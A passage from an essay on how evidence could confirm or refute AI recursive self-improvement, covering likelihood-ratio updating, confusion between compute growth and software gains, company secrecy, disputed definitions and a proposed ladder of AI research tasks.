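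Repeated successes are even more dependent on each other. Suppose a second company soon does what the first did. Once one company has succeeded, its rivals will probably succeed too, whichever hypothesis is true. If the second success has a probability of 0.9 under H₁ and 0.75 under H₂, its ratio is 1.2, and the odds rise from 2.5 to 3, a probability of 75%. If we treated it as independent, with a ratio of 3.33 again, the odds would rise to 8.3 and the probability to 89%.

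People will also disagree about the numbers in the table. A confident sceptic might give the 2030 success a probability of 0.01 under H₂ instead of 0.15, which would make the ratio 50. They would then have to change their mind a great deal if it happened, which is a good reason to ask for these probabilities now. The calculation is only about the path, so someone who ends up at 71% can still think that a seed AI built from LLMs would run out of improvements after a few generations.

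### Why a decisive test is hard to get

The amount of computation keeps growing, and this can be mistaken for self-improvement. Suppose more chips and better software together produce a 12-fold gain one year and a 24-fold gain the next. If chips alone account for a 4-fold gain in the first year and an 8-fold gain in the second, software improved 3-fold in both years. The acceleration then came from the chips, and AI's help with the research did not make software improve any faster.

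Tests of AI systems have the same problem, because evaluators usually limit how much computation an agent may use on a task. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable the models seem and how fast the best models appear to improve. A fair comparison must use the same limit for every model or report results at several limits. For research itself, Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much computation it takes to reach a fixed training error, since that separates the effect of better methods from the effect of using more computation.

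Much of the best evidence is also secret. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues warn that research could speed up enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act outside it. Outsiders can't infer much from a company's silence if it would keep quiet with or without a breakthrough, or from its announcements if it would publicise any success that made it look good. METR was able to see Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic's redactions prevented other outsiders from assessing that evidence themselves.

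Toner and colleagues list figures that companies could publish regularly, including how much computation goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people have to step in, and the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. A fixed schedule would help because a company could not then delay publishing until its figures looked favorable.

Even with open evidence, people might disagree about what it was evidence of. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) ties recursive self-improvement to AI systems' growing ability to write code without supervision, and asks what the "self" is. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report on the METR findings that Salvaggio discusses, uses the term for AI systems that create more powerful versions of themselves without human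 intervention. Recursive self-improvement is well under way by the first description but hasn't happened yet by the second. Anyone who proposes a test therefore has to say which system they mean, what counts as an improvement, and which decisions people may still make.

Clear definitions won't help if each side can explain away whatever happens. In an example from Toner and colleagues, someone who expects slow progress points out that the best models struggle with a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expects fast progress replies that the models only need better software tools. In another, the person who expects fast progress points to the growing share of research that AI can do, and the person who expects slow progress answers that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data may not resolve the dispute in advance.

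That is a little too pessimistic, because the explanations also imply predictions. If poor tools are the problem, models should handle a mouse and keyboard well soon after they get better tools. If AI has taken over only the research tasks that are easy to check, its share of research should stop rising when those tasks run out. Each side could say now how long it would wait before giving up its explanation.

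The most important tests may come too late to be useful. Christiano expects a four-year doubling of the world economy before any one-year doubling. Yudkowsky thought this much less likely, but Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on it until the world was about to end. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but found nothing that would be settled in time.

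Toner and colleagues propose watching how fast AI climbs a ladder of four research tasks, which from bottom to top are engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting the direction of research. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warn that we may see little progress there until shortly before AI can do everything. If AI took two years to get from the first rung to the second and one year to reach the third, we might guess that it would soon reach the fourth, but confirming it could be slow. Part of the work at the top is deciding what a company should study for the next two years, and finding out whether an AI had decided well could take most of that time.
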